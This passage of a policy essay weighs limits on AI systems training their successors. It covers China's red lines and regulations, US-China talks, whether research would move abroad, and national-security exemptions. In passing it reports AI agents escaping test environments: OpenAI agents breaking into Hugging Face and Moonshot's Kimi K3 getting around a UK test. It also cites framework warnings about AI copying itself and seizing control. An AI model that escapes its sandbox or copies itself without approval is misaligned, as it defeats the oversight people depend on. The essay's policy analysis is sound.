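Chinese scientists helped write a rule against AI systems copying or improving themselves unaided, which some Chinese companies now seem eager to test. It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of leading researchers founded in 2023 by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Tsinghua professors, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, all four signed a statement of red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule expressly covered building new systems of similar or greater ability.

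The red line requires people to assist in the work as well as approve it. A model that was "fully self-training" in the literal sense would therefore break the rule even if Zhipu's managers had approved every run. Level 5 of the roadmap keeps some forms of approval but could eliminate most of the assistance.

Yao and Zhang were still taking part in the dialogues in April 2026, when they joined Bengio and Russell at the fifth meeting, in London. Zhang's institute, 清华大学智能产业研究院, published an account of it, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The scientists warned that within a year, groups with little technical skill might be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage today. They asked governments to work together against such attacks and against biological misuse.

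In other unofficial talks, held in Munich in February 2026, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution also discussed the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, according to the center's *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026). The topic makes sense because both governments can oppose terrorists without slowing their own laboratories. For the same reason, agreement on misuse would be weak evidence that either would accept a limit on research.

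Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, comes closest to asking for a slowdown. In an interview with the Party's main newspaper, 人民日报 (2026), he said that it would be better to slow down slightly and make safety solid than to rush for quick results. He argued that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for all of humanity requires help from others. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview in English, subtitled "Better slow than sorry".

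An editor at a Party newspaper would not print Zeng's remarks if the subject were forbidden, so Chinese scientists have some room to argue for restraint. Zeng also said that the developed countries with the most advanced technology bear more responsibility for preventing reckless development, which a Chinese official could take to mean that the United States should slow down first.

### What the state plans and what it controls

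China's leaders have put AGI into their plans without giving it much prominence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, includes the aim to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in the translation Qian quotes. The government used the same Chinese term in 2017, when it could be read as general-purpose AI. Qian argues that it can no longer be read that way, because the new plan lists general-purpose large models separately. But AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and most of the government's concrete targets for 2026 are about putting AI to use. Qian describes Beijing as curious about AGI but not a firm believer in it.

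Chinese officials have also been writing about loss of control for longer than many Americans assume. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the idea through two versions of a safety framework issued under China's internet regulator. In September 2024 the drafters wrote that nobody could rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with people for control. A year later they added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that a third version includes a warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

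These frameworks are guidance, and China's binding rules mostly concern what reaches the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures do not cover AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. A Chinese developer could therefore let AI design and train a successor inside the company without coming under these measures.

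In May 2026 China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over its autonomous decisions. A company that runs agents in its own research is presumably the user, so officials could extend this principle to require human approval for training runs. The guidelines, as Reuters describes them, do not include that requirement. China also has not proposed evaluators who work inside companies, although its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments.

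The Chinese government already has an AI regulator and a register, and it routinely examines AI before release. It uses these for another purpose, but they are most of what it would need to restrain AI development. If China's leaders wanted to require approval for major training runs, they could probably do so faster than Congress could pass a law.

### An "intelligence explosion" in the Party's journal

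In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article on what could happen in an "intelligence explosion". According to jacquesthibs's summary, the article warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American scholar of Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

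Readers disagree about how significant the article is. It may express only the journal's view, not a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also interpret the key term, 智能爆发, more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could mean any rapid advance. On that reading, the editors have accepted that AI could become dangerous, but not necessarily that it could do so by improving itself.

The article followed two related pieces. In July *Qiushi* printed a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping, *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026), whose title means "Let technology always remain people's tool". Nine days later its website carried a piece by Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, about the OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test and into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Zhong wrote that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk. He argued that the right response was to govern AI faster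 while developing it, and certainly not to refuse to develop it. He blamed the accident partly on America's preference for letting the market lead.

The dispute over the November article's authority matters less than it seems, because the article does not call for slowing down. It is good evidence that the Party's theorists take the danger seriously, which the stag hunt described earlier requires of both players, but it does not show whether they think limiting research is the remedy.

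### The talks with Washington

Official contacts between the United States and China have produced little that would bind AI developers. Reuters expected AI to feature prominently in talks between the two governments in late September. When Xi's summit with Trump ended on 26 September, Trump rejected both slowing AI development and working with China on AI.

Trump's tone had changed by November. The day after he met Xi at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

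The military point continues a position from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Promises of this kind restrict how a state uses AI but not how quickly its companies build it, and neither government needs to give up any research to keep them. The "joint guardrails" could become more demanding, but so far the public has only Trump's summary of them.

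Americans ask whether China would keep an agreement. Trump changed his tone within eight weeks, so a Chinese negotiator who remembered September would have reason to ask the same about America.

### Why Beijing might accept a limit

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled for more than 75 years by not tolerating centers of power it does not control, and an AI system that nobody controls would be one. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) presents China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power and the country's political stability, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026).

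The Party has also accepted heavy losses to discipline technology companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest listing in history. A government that can do this can also stop a training run, but the example doesn't show whether it would do so while an American rival kept training.

Chen's fear is a less reliable reason to expect restraint than it first appears. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing worries less about rogue agents than about people using AI to tear society apart. A state with that worry will watch users and censor outputs, and it may also want stronger AI of its own. Chen wrote that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and he proposed strengthening China's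 AI security across the board.

China's shortage of chips gives it a more calculating reason to agree to a joint limit, because without one it could fall further behind. Suppose that America leads by six months of progress at today's pace, and that without a limit America would move at three times that pace and China at twice. China would then need three months to reach America's present level, compared with six if both countries were held to today's pace, so a joint limit would at first double China's delay. But without a limit, America's lead would grow by a month of today's progress every month. China's delay would reach six months after half a year and nine months after a year, while under the limit it would stay at six months.

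On these invented numbers, a Chinese leader who expects the chip shortage to last and cares about more than the next half year should prefer the limit. The argument is stronger if automated research multiplies the advantage of having more chips. It no longer holds if the leader expects China to soon move as fast as America.

### Why it might refuse

Chinese officials distrust those calling for restraint. The Straits Times reports that China dismissed the latest American warnings as "fearmongering", and that the state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's proposals a "Cold War" tactic. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun rejected warnings aimed at China while calling for cooperation on global AI governance.

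Amodei wants export controls to stay in place, and a shared limit on the speed of AI development would preserve America's lead. The Chinese government may understandably see this as a request to stay in second place. A ceiling on capability would suit China better, and an American government that wanted a deal might have to offer something like it.

The Chinese state sincerely wants to catch up. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published in the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts*, Yang Jianlei (2026) calls China's dependence on foreign training chips its main technical bottleneck, but thinks a habit of following others is the deeper problem. He writes that the key task is to move from following to leading. He also expects foreign pressure to stimulate Chinese innovation, and dismisses the fear of machines replacing people as a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgment. A reader convinced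 by Yang would see the chip shortage as a reason to work harder, and a treaty that froze the present order as a trap.

Whether China would hold back also depends on how dangerous its developers and officials think AI is. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to stop at roughly human ability has little reason to fear losing control of it and a great deal to gain by selling it, so they face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The *Qiushi* article suggests that some people in the Party take the danger more seriously than the companies do. If their view prevailed, China's incentives would no longer be those of a prisoner's dilemma.

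Even a Chinese government willing to hold back would have to restrain many ambitious people. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Local governments pay for camps where hundreds of robots practice tasks. Qian describes state laboratories that interpret national targets creatively to justify research on AGI. Local officials would be slow to report a company they had helped to fund. But this is a smaller obstacle for limits on very large training runs than for limits on ideas, because few of those models come from developers with enough chips for such a run.

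Companies in China face commercial rivalry just as companies in California do. A Chinese developer that waited 60 days would lose customers first to other Chinese developers. Its managers might privately welcome a national rule and still refuse to be the first to wait, as many American managers now say of themselves.

### Conduct that would tell them apart

Statements about human control are nearly useless for deciding between these accounts, because Chinese leaders would make them in either case. Useful evidence would be conduct that would set back a government planning to race. Suppose an American official starts out 30 percent confident that China would keep a joint limit. The probabilities below are invented, but they show how much the kind of evidence matters.

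| What the official sees | Chance of seeing it if China would keep a limit | Chance if China would not | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders call for human control of AI | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| Regulators warn of loss of control in a safety framework | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Regulators require approval for major training runs at home | 50% | 15% | 59% |
| China admits foreign inspectors to its largest data centers | 40% | 5% | 77% |

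In the earlier stag hunt, a developer held back only if it was at least 71 percent sure that its rival would too, or 35 percent if it was more afraid of losing control. On these figures, speeches leave even the more fearful official just short of 35 percent, and only inspections bring the less fearful one to 71 percent. A domestic approval requirement is stronger evidence than speeches but weaker than inspections, because the Party might want it for other reasons, such as keeping companies obedient, and could waive it for a project it considered vital.

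In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, and British researchers reported it. If a Chinese company disclosed that one of its own models had escaped, as OpenAI did in July, or postponed a model because of an escape, to its own disadvantage, that would be better evidence of caution than any framework. If the state instead gave its scarcest chips to laboratories working on self-training models and exempted them from the rules on agents, that would be a reason for more pessimism, even if the state still promised human control in every official document.

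China's refusal of a limit would suggest that it is unwilling to hold back only if the offer was reasonable. Turning down a speed limit that came with tighter chip controls would show little beyond Chinese leaders' recognition that the deal favored America. A refusal would be stronger evidence if America had offered equal inspections and a ceiling under which China could catch up. Thorbecke suggests direct channels for companies and researchers in both countries to share safety information, which would be an easier place to start because neither side would have to slow down. Each side would also learn whether the other reports its accidents voluntarily.

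## Whether research would move to places with weaker rules

Even if the United States and China agreed on a limit, a developer might avoid it by working in a third country. A limit in only one country, or one American state, would leave developers many more places to go. Opponents of limits often warn that research would leave. This could mean that researchers take jobs abroad, that a whole company moves, or that a developer keeps its staff at home but trains its models on chips in another country. It could also mean that investors put their money into foreign companies instead.

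A researcher who joins a rival takes knowledge along, so the rival gains some of what the careful developer loses. Moving a training run abroad may leave the careful developer's lead unchanged, because the same company still owns the model, but it defeats the purpose of the limit if nobody has to approve the run. Economists use the term "regulatory arbitrage" for moving an activity to a place, company or legal form where a rule does not apply.

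### Stem cell research after 2001

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into almost any type of cell and which scientists usually obtain by destroying an embryo. Federal money could pay for work on existing cell lines but not on new ones. Scientists could still use private or state money to work on new lines.

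*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect of the funding limits by counting later papers that cited 16 core stem cell papers. It compared American papers with foreign ones and used RNA interference, a method of switching off genes, as a control, because American scientists had also pioneered that field in 1998 but the limits did not affect it. In 2002 and 2003, American stem cell output was 59 percent below the level this comparison predicted. From 2004 to 2007 it was 29 percent below, though by 2007 the gap was too small to detect.

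Much of the recovery came from scientists who stayed where they were and found other money. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only in part. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million from donors within two years, and kept the work physically separate from anything federally funded. Other scientists worked with colleagues abroad. The number of papers written jointly by American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

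Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, and American scientists had a 34 percent share, the same as in RNA interference. The two results are compatible because scientists worldwide published only 42 papers in the field in its first five years, so even a severe early drop in America would hardly change the total for the decade.

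Countries with tighter rules did much worse. Scientists in Germany, France, Japan and seven other countries, most of which banned at least some of this work, produced 11 percent of the world's papers on embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 percent in other stem cell research and 25 percent in RNA interference. The laws may not have caused the whole difference, since public support for a ban may also discourage scientists from working on the subject. But the comparison suggests that banning work reduces it far more than withdrawing one source of funding does.

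The American limits also moved research within the country. States provided $250 million for the field in 2007, and California alone came to produce 30 percent of American papers. In interviews that Vakili and colleagues cite, people in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance made this a good field to enter.

### Scientists who considered leaving

Fewer scientists left than surveys at the time might have suggested. Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, surveyed 365 American stem cell scientists and 1,029 other biomedical researchers. Among heads of research groups, 34 percent of the stem cell scientists thought they would probably leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21 percent of the others. Those in states with restrictive laws were more inclined to leave. *Hard Data* (2006), a blog post that quotes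 another article by Levine, reports that heads of stem cell groups were 5.3 times as likely as their counterparts in other fields to have received a job offer from abroad in the previous year.

But these are intentions and offers, not actual moves. The addresses on scientists' papers show only a brief rise in moves abroad around 2003, too small to distinguish from chance. Moves to California increased after the state's voters approved about $3 billion for stem cell research in November 2004.

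The survey also helps explain why so few people emigrated. When Levine asked what would matter most in a move, 37 percent of group heads chose the strength of the network of collaborators at the new place, and only 15 percent chose state funding for stem cell research. But *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* found that permissive state laws strongly predicted where scientists wanted to work, at least in the field's early years. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive countries also attracted them, but that China appealed mainly to scientists of Chinese origin. That exception could matter more in AI, because many researchers at American AI companies come from China.

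### A company that followed its customers

In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe* reported that BASF's biotechnology research would go to the United States. The company's announcement, which the campaign group GM Watch reposted in *BASF moves GM division out of Europe* (2012), describes a smaller change. BASF planned to transfer 123 jobs from two German sites, mainly to Raleigh, and to cut 78. But it planned to strengthen its research in Berlin and in Ghent, Belgium, because both cities had excellent institutes and universities.

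European rules required permission to grow a genetically modified crop, which only two crops had, but they did not forbid BASF's research. BASF said that most consumers, farmers and politicians in much of Europe did not accept the technology, so it no longer made sense to develop crops only for that market. This business had also been in Raleigh since 1998, and BASF now invested $33 million in the site (BASF 2012).

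A year later, BASF (2013) gave up its applications to sell modified potatoes in Europe. The move did not protect the research from cuts. In February 2016, BASF (2016) announced that it would cut about 350 of its 700 plant biotechnology research jobs, 140 of them in North America and 180 in Europe, and drop projects that were too difficult or expensive.

BASF's 2012 move is a single case with no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of it was due to regulation and how much to hostile customers. BASF mainly left a market where it could hardly sell anything. An American limit on successor training would not shut developers out of the market in that way, because customers could still buy the models that developers were allowed to make.

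### Factories, inventors and research budgets

Economists have spent decades looking for "pollution havens", places that attract dirty industries by regulating them less. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed the evidence, nearly all of it on rules that let factories operate but made them limit or pay for pollution. Such rules have harmful short-run effects on trade, jobs and the location of plants, mostly in a few industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects are small compared with general trends in production.

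Distance seems to matter a great deal. Within New York State in the 1980s, counties under strict air pollution rules attracted 63 percent fewer relocating plants than other counties. Studies that compared whole states found little or no effect. But one study found that American multinationals with plants in strictly regulated counties increased their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. A study of British companies, however, found no sign that high environmental costs made them more likely to set up abroad.

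Researchers struggle to detect any pollution haven effect in capital-intensive industries, where companies can't easily abandon expensive plants. Frontier AI also needs enormous amounts of capital, which suggests that developers might stay put too. But environmental rules cost companies little. The average American factory spent 0.4 percent of its turnover on complying with them in 2005, and paper mills, steelworks and oil refineries spent about 1 percent. A limit that took away a tenth of a developer's research speed would give it a much stronger reason to move.

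Taxes give a better idea of how inventors respond. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2015) used patents from 1977 to 2000 to follow inventors across eight rich countries. It estimated how the number of top 1 percent inventors working in a country changes with the share of top earnings they keep after tax. The elasticity was about 0.03 for inventors in their home country and about 1 for foreigners. If a government raised its top tax rate from 40 to 46 percent, top earners would keep 54 cents of an extra dollar instead of 60, or 10 percent less. The country would lose about 0.3 percent of its own top inventors and about 10 percent of the foreign ones.

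Inventors were less sensitive to a country's taxes if their employer did a large share of its research there. That should help keep people at the big American laboratories, although the many foreigners among them are the most likely to leave. Unlike a tax, a training limit doesn't directly reduce a researcher's pay, but it may take away the work the researcher most wants to do.

Research spending moves easily over short distances. *Beggar Thy Neighbor* (2008) found that American states' tax credits for research increase research in the states that offer them, but nearly all of the increase comes from other states. The published version estimates that when the cost of research in a state rises by 1 percent, research spending there eventually falls by about 2.5 percent, and that it rises by about as much when the cost in other states rises by 1 percent. If AI companies responded in the same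 way, a rule that raised the cost of research by 10 percent in California alone would eventually move about a quarter of their research there to other states. Companies could not avoid a federal rule by moving to another state, and nothing in these results suggests that they would move abroad as readily.

### What technology companies did in Europe and California

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after that date. In the first version of their study, which covered only the first few months after the law took effect, the number of European deals fell by about 18 percent relative to American ones, and the average deal shrank by about 40 percent.

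A relative fall in investment doesn't show that the money moved to the United States, since investors may have waited or chosen other European businesses. A start-up also couldn't escape the law by moving to Texas, because the law applies to companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. It probably made companies that depend on Europeans' personal data less attractive to investors, wherever they were based.

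Large companies have responded to European rules mostly by holding back products. Meta launched its social network Threads in the United States in July 2023 but not in the EU until December. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones for about half a year after their American launch in October 2024, and blamed an EU competition law. Neither company had to move a laboratory.

In August 2024, OpenAI warned that SB 1047, California's proposed AI safety-testing law, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that it would cover any company doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by moving their headquarters. The governor vetoed the bill that September, which left both predictions untested.

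A milder law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. This is only weak evidence against the earlier warning, because SB 53 doesn't require permission for training runs or delay them, and Anthropic supported it. Companies that accept disclosure rules might still leave to avoid a 90-day wait.

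### Chinese training runs on foreign chips

The clearest case of AI work moving to avoid a rule involves Chinese companies. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of its best AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, where the engineers trained a model on the data they had brought.

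The company and most of its staff stayed in China. Only the computing took place abroad, because the American rule depended on where the chips were. The gap lasted about four years, until the licensing rule of November 2026. Moonshot reportedly feared that its releases would take twice as long without foreign chips, which suggests that such rentals had become very important.

These companies went abroad to get more and better chips, but an American developer already has the world's best supply at home. If it moved somewhere with weaker rules, it would usually have to accept fewer chips. That may change as other countries build large data centers. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a site in Abu Dhabi that they planned to expand to a gigawatt. But the chips for such a site need American export licenses, and the US government could make human approval of training runs a condition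 of the license.

### What would have to move

A frontier developer that moved abroad could not take its data centers with it. A site for frontier training may need as much electricity as a large city, and replacing one abroad would require that power, the chips and many billions of dollars. The developer's investors, largest customers and cloud providers are also mostly American.

The things a developer needs to use someone else's data center are much easier to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy in under half an hour. Staff in San Francisco can start and supervise a training run on another continent. A developer could therefore move its training abroad without relocating, as long as someone there had enough chips to rent.

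Whether moving is worthwhile depends on how severe the limit is. Suppose a developer loses *D* months of work by moving, and the limit would reduce its research speed by a share *p* if it stayed. After *t* months, a developer that stayed has done (1 − *p*)*t* months of full-speed work, and one that moved has done *t* − *D*. The developer that moved is ahead after *D*/*p* months.

The penalties in the table come from the earlier examples, with training generations 120 days apart for the two waiting periods. The assumed delay is three months for moving a whole laboratory and about a week for moving only the computing.

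| Limit | Competitive penalty | Moving the laboratory pays off after | Moving only the computing pays off after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days of approval before each major run | 2% | 150 months | 12 months |
| 14-day waiting period | 4% | 75 months | 6 months |
| 90-day waiting period | 25% | 12 months | 1 month |
| Ban on automated research | 67% | 4.5 months | 11 days |

No sensible company would relocate its staff to save two days per training run. A company might consider moving to avoid a 90-day wait if it expected the rule to last for years. However, a developer worried about its lead can't easily accept losing three months, because a rival working at triple today's pace would erase a six-month lead in two months.

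Renting chips abroad is the more serious possibility. It has drawbacks that the table leaves out, above all the risk that someone at a foreign data center steals the model. Under a severe limit, though, the saving is so large that a developer would probably look for a way to do it, unless the limit also applied to its training abroad.

### What the rule applies to

Legislators can therefore prevent much of the movement by choosing carefully what their rule covers.

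| What the rule covers | How a developer could avoid it | What the developer would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Training inside the country | Rent chips abroad | About a week, and some security |
| Models on sale in the country | Stop selling there | All its customers in that country |
| Companies based in the country, with their subsidiaries | Move the company or start a new one abroad | Staff, capital and government contracts |
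| Use of chips that need the country's export license | Find other chips | The best hardware |

A rule that covers only training inside the country is the easiest to avoid. A similar rule in a single American state would be almost pointless, since a company in San Francisco can already train its models in Tennessee.

A rule on sales is much harder to escape by moving abroad, especially when the market is large. Giving up American customers would ruin nearly any frontier developer. But a rule on sales is poorly suited to successor training, because the model that trains the successor may never be sold. A company could let AI systems run its research abroad without anyone's permission, then submit only the finished product for approval.

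To close that gap, legislators could forbid the sale of any model unless people had approved its training and the training of the models that helped build it. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for copyright. Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU must have a policy for complying with European copyright law, and the Act's preamble says this should apply wherever they trained the model. Regulators would find it harder to check how a model was developed than to test the model itself, because the evidence is inside the company.

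A rule on successor training would most naturally apply to the company. A US law could require any American developer to get human approval for a major training run, including runs by its foreign subsidiaries and on rented chips. Governments already regulate some conduct abroad this way. Since October 2022, the United States has required its citizens, wherever they work, to get a license before helping to make advanced chips in China. Renting chips in Malaysia would not exempt an American company from such a law. To avoid it, the company would have to move abroad itself or let a new foreign company do the work.

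Some researchers might found a company in a place with weaker rules. They would take a great deal of knowledge with them but not their old employer's models, chips or customers, and they would need investors willing to pay to replace these. A few famous scientists with rich backers are more likely to do this than whole laboratories. Building the company would also take time, which matters if the restriction is meant to last only a year or two.

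### How far the older cases apply to AI

Judging by these cases, a national approval rule that adds little delay is unlikely to cause a mass departure from the United States. Most stem cell scientists stayed after losing a major source of funding, polluting industries mostly stayed where they were, and large technology companies held back products instead of moving laboratories. This conclusion doesn't extend to a severe limit, because none of these cases involves a company that believed it could lose the most valuable technology in the world through a few months' delay.

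The timescales are also very different. American stem cell research took about six years to catch up with its expected level, and the country remained a leader in the field. An AI developer with a lead of about six months over China could not count on even one year to recover. The objection is right that a temporary loss is more dangerous in AI, at least if rivals can use that time to pull ahead for good.

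American stem cell research recovered because scientists got around the limits by turning to donors, states and foreign partners. This helped the country stay competitive, but it also meant that the limits restrained the research less and less. Similarly, if American AI developers kept their lead by training successor models in Abu Dhabi without approval, the United States would stay competitive but lose most of the safety benefit of its restrictions.

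Whether a limit on successor training would push research to places with weaker rules depends a good deal on how many chips such training needs. As long as training a new frontier model requires a vast cluster, only a few places can host the work, and the United States controls much of their chip supply. If AI systems find ways to train equally capable successors on a few hundred chips, a company could rent enough in dozens of countries, and governments would find the training much harder to detect.

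## Whether limits on companies would push the work into state security programs

A developer could escape a limit without going abroad if its own government took over the work or hired the company to do it. Some people expect governments to respond to limits this way. A government would value AI that can build better AI, because it could use the results for cyberattack and defense, weapons design and spying. Legislators also often exempt national security when they regulate companies. If they banned private successor training, the government might be the only developer in the country still allowed to do it. It could recruit engineers whose old work was now illegal and classify what they did, so the research would continue with fewer people able to see it.

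The worry that limits would push the work into state security programs partly conflicts with the competitiveness objection. If a state program continued the work at full speed, the United States might keep its lead over China, and the limit would mostly fail to make anyone safer. Someone who argues that a limit would both end that lead and move the work into the Pentagon has to assume that the Pentagon would be slower than the companies.

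### What the exemptions cover

The European Union's exemption is broad. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. But under *Recital 24*, the Act still covers a system sold for both military and civilian purposes. It also covers a military system that someone uses for civilian purposes or policing, even temporarily. A post on Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, adds that other laws may narrow the exemption and that officials will struggle to separate national security from public security.

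The exemption currently makes little difference to successor training. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a system or model goes on the market, so the Act does not cover most of a company's internal research either. The exemption would matter if the EU required approval for training runs and kept the present wording.

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the largest models. *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that all three states exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's legislation and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also define a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental body, so a federal laboratory is not a developer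 under either law. In any case, the US Constitution prevents states from regulating federal agencies directly.

These laws still apply to contractors, such as a company that trains a model for the Pentagon. However, *California SB 53* (2025) does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. If a contract made a training run secret, it could override the company's duty to report an accident during that run. The bill that the Illinois General Assembly debated had no such clause, although federal secrecy law might well override it too.

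None of the three states requires permission for a training run, so their laws give little reason to move research into a government security program, but a federal ban might. American courts presume that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). If Congress forbade any "person" to start an autonomous training run, the Pentagon would probably still be free to start one. Congress could prevent this by naming federal agencies and their contractors in the law, and by choosing an approver with the security clearance to examine classified runs.

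### The US government's growing role

The US government has become more involved in frontier AI, so far mostly by working through companies. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, part of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 annual report, advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for reaching AGI. It recommended multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and asked that the secretary of defense give AI a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the defense supply system, which requires suppliers to fill such orders before others. Despite the program's name, the main recommendations did not include a secret government laboratory.

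Trump's November 2025 order *Launching the Genesis Mission* also compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It told the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, to combine its supercomputers and scientific data, train scientific models on them, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The order concentrates on fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and materials. The department will gain experience with training models and supervising agents, although AI that runs fusion experiments is different from AI that trains its successor. The department is also relying on the companies. By December 2025, 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed agreements to take part.

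The government's most forceful step came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system, even though an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The department needed no new law to do this. The government therefore already has considerable power over developers, but blocking a trained model is much easier than building the next one.

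On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), it will coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a security matter, but the group sounds like a committee to coordinate policy. Its members also include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, Trump said it would consult consumers and religious organizations, and nothing in the announcement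 assigned it to train models.

The military's interest in automating AI research dates back to at least 2016, when the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a program called Data-Driven Discovery of Models. The program tried to automate the work of a data scientist. A user who knew a subject but not machine learning would supply data and a question, and the system would choose and tune a model. That is far simpler than building a frontier model. A classified program today could be much more ambitious, and the lack of an announcement would be weak evidence that no such program exists.

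In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Cheng and Katzke argue that as its security concerns grow, the US government will gain control of AI companies gradually, through a changing mix of policies, and is unlikely to take them over outright. The events of June 2026 fit this prediction well. If Cheng and Katzke are right, there may be no single moment when the research moves to the state. An approval rule could itself be a step toward state control if an intelligence agency did the approving, because its officials would see every developer's plans and could stop any run. The same rule under a civilian regulator would give the security services much less influence.

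### Buying a model and building one

A government can obtain frontier AI in several ways, and a limit on companies affects each of them differently.

| Arrangement | Who decides on the next training run | Effect of a limit on companies |
|---|---|---|
| An agency pays to use a company's model | The company | The agency has to wait for better models too |
| A company trains a model under a government contract | The company and the agency | The limit applies unless legislators exempt contractors |
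| A government laboratory trains its own model | The government | None, unless the law also covers agencies |

American agencies mostly use the first arrangement. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined maximum, $800 million, is about 0.1% of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026. Buying is a bargain for the government because customers and investors pay for nearly all of the research.

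The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests how officials would react to a limit on companies. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon quickly reached an agreement with OpenAI. Officials changed suppliers because that was much easier than building a model. A law that slowed every American company would take away this option and give the government more reason to start its own program or to exempt its contractors, which would be easier.

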